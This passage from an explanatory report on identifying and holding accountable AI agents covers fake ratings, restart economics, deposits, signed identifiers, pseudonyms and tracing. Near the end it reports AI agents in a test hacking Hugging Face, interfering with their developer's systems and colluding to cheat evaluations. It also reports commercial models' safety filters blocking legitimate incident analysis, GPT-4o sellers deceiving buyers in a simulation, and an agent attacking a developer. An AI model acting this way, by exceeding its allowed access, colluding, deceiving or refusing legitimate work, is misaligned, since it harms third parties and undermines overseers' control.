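The ratings were even less reliable. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it checks only the address that submits the rating, so an owner can get around the rule by creating a new address. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a single rating can be almost any number, so one extreme rating could have reduced the most-rated agent's score to zero, even though its 1,552 ratings averaged 99.9.

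Xiong and colleagues also found that even if ratings had to fall between 0 and 100, one extra top rating would lift a typical agent's score above 90. The transaction fee for that rating was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

To estimate how much manipulation there was, they traced where each reviewer's address got its first funds. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because they shared a funding source with other reviewers. A shared source suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also gave the same few scores, with the same labels, to long lists of agents, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents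 on Base with none.

The study measured fake reviewers, but did not measure how often a badly rated agent returned under a new identity or whether anyone lost money as a result. Its findings are still directly relevant to restarts. A replacement agent should need months to earn a good reputation, and that delay is a large part of the reason to keep the old identity. On these registries, the operator could usually buy the replacement a good reputation for about five cents or less.

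### What an established agent can lose

Where ratings are harder to fake, restarting can still be expensive even if a new identifier is cheap. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can at any point cheat, abandon the reputation it has built and start again. The model treats how good the reputation is separately from how long a record supports it, because a perfect score from three customers attracts less business than the same score from 3,000. An operator that starts again pays the direct expense of returning to the market and loses business while it rebuilds both.

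Suppose an established shopping agent earns its operator $40 a week more than an unknown one would, and a replacement would close that gap steadily over ten weeks. Restarting then costs about $200 in lost earnings, even if the new identifier is free. If customers catch one act of cheating in ten, the operator has no reason to cheat for less than $20.

But a good reputation also attracts bigger jobs, which give the operator bigger opportunities to steal. If a customer trusts the agent with $5,000, the operator can take the money, lose the $200 and still be well ahead, even if the theft is certain to be detected. Gatta and colleagues therefore treat reputation as both a discipline and a temptation. It is most useful when a single job is worth little compared with future business.

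Reputation also has less influence on a seller who plans to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose 44% before they left the site. A copy of the retailer's agent that shuts down after one conversation is in the same position as those sellers throughout that conversation.

Memory is probably the easiest part of a long-lived agent to replace, though it is often the first thing people mention when they argue that such agents have something to lose. An operator can copy an agent's saved files, including everything it has learned about its work, into a new agent. The operator can't copy what other people control, such as the ratings on a marketplace, the age of an account, a customer's permission to charge her card, or money that a platform is holding. If GitHub had closed MJ Rathbun's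 account, the operator could have moved the agent's files to a new account within minutes, but the new account would have had no history.

An operator might also get around this by buying an established identity. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so an operator with a bad record could buy one with a good record. The chance to sell a name can also encourage good conduct. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Tadelis in which traders behave well to the end because they hope to sell their good names when they leave. But a buyer who wants the name for one large theft has no such reason to protect it.

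Links between agents could also help answer the restart objection. If the provider records that one copy descends from another, it can apply a complaint about the first to the second. Chan and colleagues suggest recording these links, but note that a user can break them by pasting the old conversation into a new session. To catch this, a provider could look for similar text across one customer's sessions. That would be more intrusive, and Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate only in high-stakes uses. An operator could also avoid this check by switching providers.

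Breaking the link would still put the retailer at a disadvantage if platforms treated every agent without a known ancestor as a newcomer. The retailer could escape its agent's bad record, but the replacement would have to pay in advance or accept a low limit on messages. Friedman and Resnick's result implies that honest newcomers would have to face the same treatment.

### What still works after a restart

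When an operator can restart an agent at will, an identifier for each copy is nearly useless for reputation, because the operator can discard a bad record. It is also useless for punishing the agent, because an identical replacement can earn or achieve whatever the punished copy would have. A thick identity, which followed an agent's goals across its copies, would avoid this problem if anyone could establish it. An identifier for each copy can still help with tasks that don't depend on the copy continuing to run.

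Halting a running agent is the most urgent of these. Chan and colleagues imagine an assistant that recommends films and products, malfunctions without its user noticing, and begins to spam discussion forums. Each forum can block it, but it can move on to the next one. If the forums all report the same identifier, the company that runs the assistant can see that the complaints concern one agent and shut it down. The user didn't want the spam and has no reason to restart the agent. Halting an agent achieves much less when its operator wants the harm, because the operator can start another copy, perhaps within minutes.

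A restart also leaves the old copy's record intact, if someone has kept one. An investigator can use the old identifier to retrieve the conversation in which the copy went wrong, even if the retailer has replaced that copy 50 times since. Frequent restarts make the identifier more useful for this purpose, because without it the investigator might have to search thousands of nearly identical conversations. The record can still be lost if the operator deletes it, so it is safer with another party.

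If each identifier leads to the operator, restarting an agent many times can help an investigator. A company that uses 30 identifiers in a week leaves 30 records that point to it, and that many replacements would look suspicious. Chan and colleagues describe a scammer whose agent creates other agents, possibly through several AI companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone service stores each caller's identifier with its record of the call. The police can then trace any of the callers to the original agent, its user and the other agents it created. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might make these links anyway by tracing internet addresses, and that identifiers may mainly speed up investigations rather than make new ones possible. The scammer could also use an AI company that doesn't issue identifiers, unless the telephone service refused to connect agents without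 one.

Counting incidents by system version works for a similar reason. If 200 copies each receive one complaint and then disappear, separate records for each copy would show 200 apparent accidents. A single record for the version would show one serious problem, and complaints about new copies the retailer starts would be added to it. Individual identifiers are still needed to count the total number of copies and calculate the fault rate. Twelve faulty copies out of 200 would be alarming, whereas 12 out of 40,000 might be bad luck. A trivial edit to the system could reset the version's count too, unless the model provider or a platform decides when two versions are substantially the same.

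These uses also affect deterrence. The copy's identifier adds almost nothing to the operator's loss, *L*, but it can raise the chance of detection, *p*, by helping the customer make a verifiable complaint. If that chance rises from one in ten to one in two, the loss needed to deter an offence that gains the operator $5 falls from $50 to $10. The law or a platform could then impose that loss on the operator, which can't replace itself as easily as it can replace a copy.

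### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies differ in how well they work against a large group of copies and against an operator that returns under another company's name.

| Remedy | If the operator restarts one copy | If 200 copies act at once | If the operator returns as another company | Cost to honest operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $500 deposit per operator | It must pay another $500 | Too small | It must pay another $500 | Low for most, but hard on the smallest |
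| More than $50 per copy | It must pay for the new copy | Deters | It must pay for every copy again | A lot of money tied up |
| A limit on each new operator's activity | The limit stays the same | Caps the total gain | It starts again at the low limit | A slow start |
| A ban on the operator | The ban covers the new copy | Stops them all, but only after the first harm | Fails unless somebody checks who owns the company | Well-behaved copies stop too |
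| Correction of the version | The new copy has the correction | Prevents a repeat | It can bring back the old version | Usually low |

Deposits are fairer than entry fees because an honest operator eventually gets the money back. Friedman and Resnick noted that a deposit, unlike a fee, needs a central authority to decide when someone has forfeited it. That authority would have to guard against false complaints from competitors, who could create fake customers as easily as others create fake reviewers.

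Differences in wealth are a problem for both entry fees and deposits. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a rich player cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. An entry fee would have to exceed 100 points to stop the rich player from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in total and would never join. A $500 deposit could similarly keep out a student with one experimental agent while barely troubling a large retailer. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit makes honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort an agent's operator puts into quality.

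One promising design attaches the deposit to a particular claim. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertisement and the seller's ratings. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers learned to exploit them and advertised low-quality goods as high-quality. Deception fell in another version of the market, where sellers could back an advertisement with money. A buyer who discovered that the advertisement was false could pay a fixed fee to challenge it and collect that money.

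Such a deposit grows with the number of sales, however many agents make them, and it gives victims a reason to report. Newer agents might find ways around the scheme that GPT-4o, an old model, missed. The scheme also relies on a fact that someone can check after the sale, and it would be harder to agree on whether the retailer's ninth message was persistent or abusive.

Limiting what newcomers can do reduces the gain from causing harm instead of increasing the loss. If a messaging platform allowed a new operator to contact only 50 customers in its first month, however many copies of its agent it ran, the retailer could make no more than $250 by pestering each of them once. The single $500 deposit would then be large enough again. The limit has to apply to the operator, since a limit of 50 customers per copy would allow 200 copies to contact 10,000.

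Zhang and colleagues have designed a limit for payments that holds even if nobody knows which agents share an operator. Each agent gives every agent it trusts a credit line, capped at the amount it is willing to risk. A payment can go through only along a chain of credit lines with enough unused credit. Suppose honest agents have extended two $10 credit lines to agents that a fraudster controls. The fraudster can create thousands more agents and have them extend each other $1,000 credit lines, but honest agents will never have more than $20 at risk with the whole group. If a payment gets a bad review, the credit behind it is permanently lost.

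Zhang and colleagues tested the system with six months of Ethereum data and up to 10,000 invented identities, and the amount at risk stayed within the limit. The system still needs some trusted parties to get started, as expected from Douceur's work. A new seller must pay one of them for its first connection, which is another form of dues. According to Friedman and Resnick, limiting how much business newcomers can do is more wasteful than charging them a fee, because a fee benefits whoever receives it, while lost business benefits nobody.

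An operator can lose much more from a ban than from forfeiting any practical deposit. If the retailer earns $20,000 a month through a messaging platform, the threat of a ban easily outweighs a $1,000 gain from pestering. Because the loss is so large, a ban would be a harsh response to one hijacked copy, and a platform might do better to suspend only the retention agent and let the retailer keep sending delivery notices.

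Bans also require what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding, in which somebody verifies a person or company and links the agent to it, without necessarily publishing the name. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to play it. Closing those accounts one by one would have been futile unless Spotify could tell that they belonged to the same person. For agent ratings, Xiong and colleagues likewise recommend grouping reviewers by a verified identity or a common source of funds, and limiting the influence of each group instead of each address.

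The best remedy for careless instructions is to correct the version that contains them. Easy restarts help here because they spread the correction to every copy at once. A malicious retailer, however, would keep the old version. Its provider could refuse to run those instructions, but the retailer could reword them, and nobody could stop it from running an open model on its own machines.

For that kind of operator, some combination of a deposit, a limit and a ban is likely to work better than any one of them alone. Even the combination would fail if the operator could register each time as a company that nobody connected with the last one, so its success depends heavily on what an issuer checks before it hands out an identifier.

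## Issuing an identifier that others can check

Anyone can make up an identifier for an AI agent. The retailer could number its copies from 1 to 200, and the numbers would help its own staff. But a customer who received a message marked "copy 163" couldn't check that copy 163 existed, wrote the message, or belonged to the retailer. Strangers can rely on an identifier only if somebody connects it to a responsible party, signs it so that forgeries can be detected, and withdraws it when something goes wrong.

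### A record for one copy

Constructing the string is the easy part of issuing an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest a system identifier, shared by all instances of a system, followed by a colon and an identifier for the individual instance. The copy that harassed the customer would be identified as P07-RET14:000163.

Numbering copies in order lets outsiders estimate how many there are, which the retailer might not want. If five customers compared messages and the highest number was 163, the formula that Allied statisticians used to estimate German tank production from serial numbers would give a total of about 195 copies. A random string doesn't reveal the total and is harder for a fraudster to guess.

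The string is useful because of the information attached to it. Chan and colleagues would start by attaching a document describing the system, a database of its past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. A fuller record for the retailer's copy might look like this, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | P07-RET14:8c41e09b7d52 | Anyone the agent contacts |
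| Operator | The retailer's legal name and company number | Anyone the agent contacts |
| Purpose | AI agent for customer retention | Anyone the agent contacts |
| Where to complain | A web address that the issuer runs | Anyone the agent contacts |
| Status | Withdrawn on 4 December 2026 at 15:20 | Anyone the agent contacts |
| Permission | May message customers on list 7, at most twice a day each, until 31 December | The messaging platform |
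| Version | Model name, list of tools, fingerprint of the instructions | The model provider and regulators |
| Parent | None | The platform, the provider and regulators |
| Helpers it started | P07-ORD02:51be77a03c9f | The platform, the provider and regulators |
| Incidents | One complaint, 4 December 2026 | The platform, the provider and regulators |
| Copy and customer | Copy 163, customer reference 88-2041 | The retailer, and a court that orders disclosure |
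| Signatures | The retailer for its own entries, the provider for the model and account | Anyone can check them |

The fingerprint is a short string that a computer calculates from the instructions. Changing one word of the instructions changes the fingerprint, but nobody can recover the text from it. The retailer can therefore keep its instructions private but cannot pretend later that they were different.

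Somebody also has to check the operator's name. An issuer might look up the retailer in a public register and confirm that the applicant works there. Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the record could also name a manager who reviews the agent's actions or an insurer that has accepted some of the risk. If a marketing firm and a toolmaker helped run the agent, the record could also list them and what each controls, which would save the customer much of her search.

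### How a stranger checks it

Suppose the customer's messaging app shows her the identifier and the public part of the record. Chan and colleagues set out four conditions for relying on the identifier. It must have reached her unchanged, the issuer it names must have issued it, it must belong to the agent writing to her, and she must trust the issuer. A different attack targets each of the first three conditions.

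Tampering means altering the record on its way to her, for example by replacing the retailer's name with a competitor's. The encryption that already protects ordinary websites prevents this.

A fraudster could instead invent a record and claim that P07, the model provider, issued it. To prevent that, P07 signs its records with a secret key, and the app checks the signature with P07's public key. A third party has to confirm that the public key belongs to P07, as certificate authorities do for websites.

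In the third attack, the fraudster takes a real identifier from one of the retailer's messages and attaches it to messages from his own agent. The record is genuine, so its signature passes the check. The defence is to tie the identifier to each message by giving the retailer's copy its own key, which it uses to sign every message together with the recipient and the time. The signature then won't match if the fraudster moves it to different words. If he resends an old message unchanged, the recipient can tell from the signed time that it is old.

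Even then, a signature shows only that somebody had the key. The retailer runs the software, so it could give all 200 copies the same key or let an employee sign with it. A hijacked copy would put a valid signature on the attacker's words. If the provider ran the copies and held their keys, which is possible with a managed service like Anthropic's, the retailer would find it harder to mix them up. Chan and colleagues warn that people may trust identifiers too much and accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show what failed. They think investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive.

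Cryptography can't satisfy the fourth condition at all. Chan and colleagues recount in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checking. A 2009 study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certification. Honest issuers also make mistakes. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4, but by April 2024 it had not updated the document describing the system.

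### Signed requests and permission

An agent that visits a website can sign its requests in much the same way. Its operator publishes a public key at a fixed web address. The agent's software signs the name of the site, the time and other parts of each request, and the site fetches the key and checks the signature. The site can then tell whose software sent the request without relying on a line of text that claims to identify the agent.

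Flanagan explains that identifying the software behind a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it.

An agent can show its permissions with a delegation token, a signed string that lists what its holder may do and until when. OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their Google account without giving the app their password, already uses tokens. In the retailer's case, an employee would log in to the messaging platform and approve the retention agent. The platform would issue a token for two messages per customer per day until 31 December, and the agent would present it with each message. The platform could then enforce the limit itself by rejecting a third message to the same customer that day.

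Tokens can also be used to limit what helper agents do. Suppose the copy starts a second agent to look up the customer's past orders. If it passed on its own token, the helper could send messages too, and the platform couldn't tell the two apart. A better system would exchange the token for a narrower one that names both agents and lets the helper read one customer's orders for ten minutes. The token should also work only with the agent's key, because a thief could use a stolen ordinary token as freely as the agent could.

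*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, combines these checks. For every consequential request, a service would verify the operator's signature, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh "are you sure?" sent to the person. It would then issue a receipt that the person could use to challenge what the agent did. The service's own limits matter most when an agent is hijacked, because the agent can still have a valid signature and permission.

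The standards for this are unfinished. At IETF 127, the Internet Engineering Task Force's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group met jointly with WIMSE, a group that works on how running programs identify themselves across several systems. According to Flanagan, they discussed how OAuth's identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Agents that create other agents make this harder, since it isn't obvious what a service needs to know about the agents they create. A separate exploratory session, AUDIT, dealt with delegation and traceability. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use such mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as building them.

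### Copies, branches and mergers

An issuer needs rules for what happens to an identifier when somebody reloads, copies or combines agents. Chan and colleagues propose these.

| Event | Rule | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reloading a saved conversation | Keep the old identifier, or link a new one to it | The copy resumes on Monday with Friday's history and Friday's complaint |
| Branching, when one history continues in two directions | Give each branch a new identifier and link both to the original | The retailer duplicates the copy halfway through a conversation |
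| Combining several instances | Give the composite a new identifier and link it to its parts | A drafting agent and a checking agent together write each message |
| Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data | Give the result a new system identifier and link it to the old one | The retailer trains the model on its best sales calls |

The links are useful between branches as well as between parent and copy. If one branch becomes abusive an hour after the split, anyone dealing with the other branch would want to know.

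Under these rules, the retailer could rewrite its agent's instructions completely and keep the same system identifier. Chan and colleagues treat instructions as part of an instance's context, and the system identifier changes when the underlying model does. Since careless instructions are a likely cause of harm, the version's record should include the fingerprint of the instructions, so that an investigator can at least see when they changed.

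The provider may also be unable to apply the rules. It can easily issue an identifier when somebody presses a "new chat" button on its own website. But if a customer's software sends questions to two instances and merges the answers, the provider sees only the two instances, not the composite. The retailer's own software also determines where one copy ends and the next begins. The provider can confirm the account and the model, but it has to rely on the retailer to report the number of copies.

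### Withdrawing an identifier and keeping the record

The issuer can withdraw an identifier by adding it to a public list, but this works only if everyone who deals with the agent checks the list. It can instead issue credentials that expire quickly, and stop renewing them when it wants to withdraw the identifier. If the retailer's copy needs a new credential every ten minutes and sends six messages an hour, it can send about one more after the issuer stops renewing. Shorter lifetimes stop agents faster, but they also stop honest agents whenever the issuer's computers fail.

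Withdrawing the copy's identifier should also stop its helpers. A platform that records each agent's parent can suspend the copy and all its helpers, although some of the helpers may have done nothing wrong.

The record has to remain available after the identifier is withdrawn. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a way to make deletions visible. Each time an agent acts, its software produces a signed record containing the identifiers of the agent, its owner, the session, the task and the decision that authorised the action. The record also contains the fingerprint of the agent's previous record. If the retailer deleted the record of its ninth message, the tenth record would contain the fingerprint of a missing record, which Hood would treat as evidence of forgery or omission.

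The retailer could still delete the last twenty records from a chain like this without leaving a gap, or rebuild the whole chain if it held the signing key. Sending the newest fingerprint to the recipient with every message makes both riskier, because the customer or the platform can show that a later record existed. But a fingerprint can't restore what the record contained, so somebody other than the retailer should also keep a copy of the record.

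Hood also ties an agent's identifier to its owner. A new owner needs a new identifier, so an operator with a bad history couldn't buy an identifier with a good one unless the seller secretly handed over the keys. The proposal is one person's draft, which the IETF has not adopted. The 1 June version was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

### Who should issue identifiers

| Issuer | What it is well placed to check | Main weakness |
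|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which account called which model, and when | Can't see agents that run on somebody's own machine |
| Registry that issues pseudonyms | The operator's identity, once, at registration | Holds the link between every pseudonym and its owner |
| Legal Entity Identifier scheme | That a company exists and who may act for it | Knows nothing about the agent's behaviour |
| State | The legal identity of its citizens and companies | Has little hold over foreign operators, and may misuse the data |

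The model provider is the natural first choice to issue identifiers because it already has the account and the records. But it has a conflict of interest, since the retailer is its customer and it loses money by withdrawing identifiers. It also can't help with open models. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. A similar service could have given MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, an identifier that nobody could forge, and Shambaugh could still have had no idea who ran the agent.

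Financial regulators already use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies companies. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, Kech (2026) argues that it should also be the basis for identifying companies' agents. More than 100 jurisdictions include the LEI in regulatory reporting, and a digital version, the vLEI, lets software check whether a person or system may act for a company. Agent-Anchor, a prototype that has not been deployed, lets a customer on a call with a voice agent verify in real time that the agent came from the company it claims to represent. Kech runs the foundation behind the LEI, so he has an interest in its success, but he makes a good argument that the company stays the same while the model changes. A vLEI would help the retailer's customer even if the retailer replaced its agent every night. It would be less helpful against an owner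 who sets up a new company after each ban.

Estonia plans to have the state issue identifiers to AI agents. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", which would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within defined limits that others could verify and audit, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The limits might allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document or spend up to a fixed sum, as ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* explains. Estonia has an advantage because its public services already rely on digital identities and signatures.

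Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* points out that Michal's announcement included no start date or method of enforcement. The announcement also left unclear whether the codes would apply to agents that Estonians use, agents that Estonian companies develop, or any agent that handles Estonian data. If the retailer and its customer were in different countries, that choice would decide whether the scheme covered the customer.

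These issuers can share the work. A state or the LEI scheme could confirm that the retailer exists, the provider could sign for the model and the account, and the retailer could number its copies. An error by one issuer would then affect only part of the record. But each extra party makes the system slower and more expensive, which is hard to justify for an agent that only reads public web pages. Chan and colleagues would concentrate on agents that make large payments or contact people, which would include the retailer's agent because it contacts people.

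### What an identifier reveals about people

Few people would object if the retailer had to put its name on its agents. But an agent that works for a private person raises Flanagan's worry that services could combine what they learn about its user. She mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and others who are looking for affordable housing or wondering whether they can afford to retire. With a shared identifier, shops, landlords and insurers could match their records without knowing the person's name.

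Websites already use cookies to track the pages people visit, but an agent's requests can also reveal what its user is trying to do and what she is willing to accept. Chan and colleagues fear that advertisers and political campaigns could use identifiers to find particular agents and try to influence them. Companies might rank users and refuse service to the agents of those who scored badly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, adds that attackers could use leaked activity logs to pick out valuable agents to target and plant hostile instructions on the sites those agents visit most.

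Hood's draft would make this worse in one respect, by requiring every request to carry an identifier for the agent's owner, which must lead to a document recording the owner's legal identity. This suits a company's purchasing agent, but a private person's agent would have to give every shop the equivalent of its owner's passport number.

Pseudonyms could keep businesses from linking their records of the same agent. A registry would check the user's identity once and then give her agent a different identifier for each business it dealt with, as some login systems already do for people. An airline might know the agent as K41 and a pharmacy might know it as T90, and neither could match the two. If the agent defrauded the airline, the airline would report K41, and a court could order the registry to disclose the user's name.

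This works well for the retailer's customer, who would need only the pseudonym and a court willing to act, but less well for halting agents. When a malfunctioning agent spams ten forums, the forums can't tell that their ten pseudonyms belong to one agent. They would have to send their complaints to the registry, which could connect the complaints and suspend the agent without naming its user. The registry would need staff who respond within minutes, which most company and vehicle registries don't have.

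Pseudonyms also provide limited privacy. An airline needs a passenger's real name, and a shop needs an address for the parcel. Two businesses could match their records by name, address or payment card. The model provider would still see the text of everything the agent did through its service. So a pseudonym protects a person mainly while she is browsing, comparing prices or asking questions, before she has to reveal who she is.

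The harder problem is that the user has to trust the registry's staff not to look up the name behind her pseudonym, its security to keep hackers out, and the courts to refuse weak requests. The registry could divide the decryption key so that opening a record required both a court and an independent privacy regulator. That would protect her from a corrupt employee or one careless judge, but it would not protect a journalist in a country whose government controls the registry, the regulator and the courts, because that government could order her record opened.

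For this reason, a universal requirement would be a mistake. A reasonable compromise would require companies to identify the agents they use to contact the public, but let individuals use pseudonyms or no identifier unless their agents do something consequential, such as moving large sums of money. Some harm by individuals' agents would then go untraced. The compromise would be familiar, because telephone and internet companies already hold their customers' names and disclose them under legal process. However, an agent registry could link together far more of a person's life than a phone bill does.

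### Whether an agent has to announce itself

So far, few agents identify themselves in a way that others can check. The best independent measurement is Staufer and colleagues' count of 7 out of 30 agents at the end of 2025. Larger numbers usually measure something else. Kech cites a finding that automated traffic made up 53% of web activity in 2025, but that includes every kind of bot. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from links in AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but most of those visits were by people doing research, and the initial number was very small.

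Loosemore expects that some agents will never identify themselves. Agents that run in the cloud can sign their requests, and some now do. Others work inside the user's browser or phone, with her cookies and account, so their activity may look exactly like her own to the site. He advises services to prepare for both kinds of agent.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, is testing whether a website can require AI agents to identify themselves. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent identifying itself as Google Chrome in Amazon's store. That October, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity that it requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store, and that Perplexity had refused. Amazon sued in November. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and presented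 it as an attack on users' freedom to choose their own assistants.

The label a browser uses to identify itself is weak evidence of deception. The label is a line of text that the browser can set to anything, and new browsers imitate popular ones because websites have often withheld features from browsers they didn't recognise. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that Chrome's label includes the names of technology from Firefox and Safari.

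In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to buy from Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court wrote that the agent "is a tool, not a person". McCarthy stresses that the ruling was narrow (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for damages, and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

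Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's change of approach in an amended complaint of 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords, and had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

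Amazon's security argument has some merit, since an attacker who hijacked a shopping agent could spend a customer's money. But Amazon already knows whose account an agent is using, so it has a person to hold responsible. It lacks a way to tell when software is acting for that person, and it has commercial reasons to want one. An agent can ignore the sponsored products at the top of Amazon's search results, and Amazon itself complains that agents bypass its personalised pages.

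An agent's maker has good reason not to identify it if identified agents are likely to be blocked. Perplexity and Meta would gain little from signing their agents' requests to Amazon, however well the signatures worked. Chan and colleagues recommend that services slow down agents without identifiers instead of blocking them, which would give honest operators a reason to use identifiers. Operators would have more reason to do so if sites that demanded identification also promised not to use it to exclude competitors. Neither policy would persuade an operator who intends harm. An investigator who meets an agent with no identifier has to start with the traces its actions leave in other people's records.

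## Tracing a harmful act back to an operator

Suppose the retailer's agent pesters a second customer, this time with messages that carry no identifier and come from a sender she has never heard of. She has the text, the times and the name of the sending account. To trace the messages to the retailer, an investigator would preserve the evidence, check any identifier that turns up, follow accounts and network addresses, ask model providers to search their records, and confirm the answer before anyone acts on it.

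### From a message to a company

Preserving evidence comes first because most of it belongs to companies that delete old records. The customer should keep the original messages as well as screenshots, because screenshots leave out technical details. The investigator should ask the messaging platform, and any provider that might be involved, to keep their records for the hours in question. A company may agree to this without a court order, since keeping records is a much smaller favour than handing them over. After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, Scott Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive, according to The Shamblog.

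If the investigator finds an identifier, its issuer can confirm whether it is genuine and which operator it belongs to. That could end the search within an hour, although a genuine identifier can still be attached to words that a different agent produced.

Without one, the investigator traces the accounts involved, starting with the messaging platform's record of the sending account and its network address. That address may belong to a cloud company, which knows who rented the machine. Each company has only part of the information needed to identify the operator, and may want a court order before revealing it.

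Some evidence leads to innocent people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed online, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The agents also sent some of their traffic through a stranger's application on Modal, a cloud platform. An investigator who stopped at the credentials or the application would have accused someone uninvolved in the intrusion.

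When accounts and addresses don't identify the operator, the model provider's records still might, if someone can find the right calls in them. Any candidate the provider finds then has to be checked against a separate record, such as the retailer's list of which copy of the agent contacted which customer.

### Two inquiries into one intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had plenty of evidence when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff had reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The software looked to them like a tool for security research. They had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

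They did not know who ran the agents or which model the agents used. It might have been a commercial model whose safety rules somebody had bypassed through prompting, or an open model with no such rules. The difference mattered for tracing because only a commercial provider would have records to search.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

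Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI already had some reason to look at its own agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in its research network. Responders linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity disabled an internal server, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

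The breakthrough came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. This interference was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's responders at first saw no connection between the two. But their investigation led them to an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service, where they found Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

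Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. It also reported finding the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside storage account during its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison identifies the exchange about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

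The credentials, the server name and the storage account linked the two companies' inquiries, because each was distinctive and appeared in both companies' evidence. But neither company could see the other's evidence, and a server's name may mean nothing to someone who doesn't know whose server it is. The companies compared findings only because the agents had caused unrelated trouble in OpenAI's systems that weekend. Otherwise, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

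Hugging Face needed the name of the company that ran all the agents, so an identifier for each agent would have added little here. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups that reviewed the incident, found that about 700 agents had worked together on the attack.

Guessing who was responsible would have been risky. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. Someone listing suspects in July, using only what the labs had admitted by then, would have had no good way to choose among them.

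### When the provider notices first

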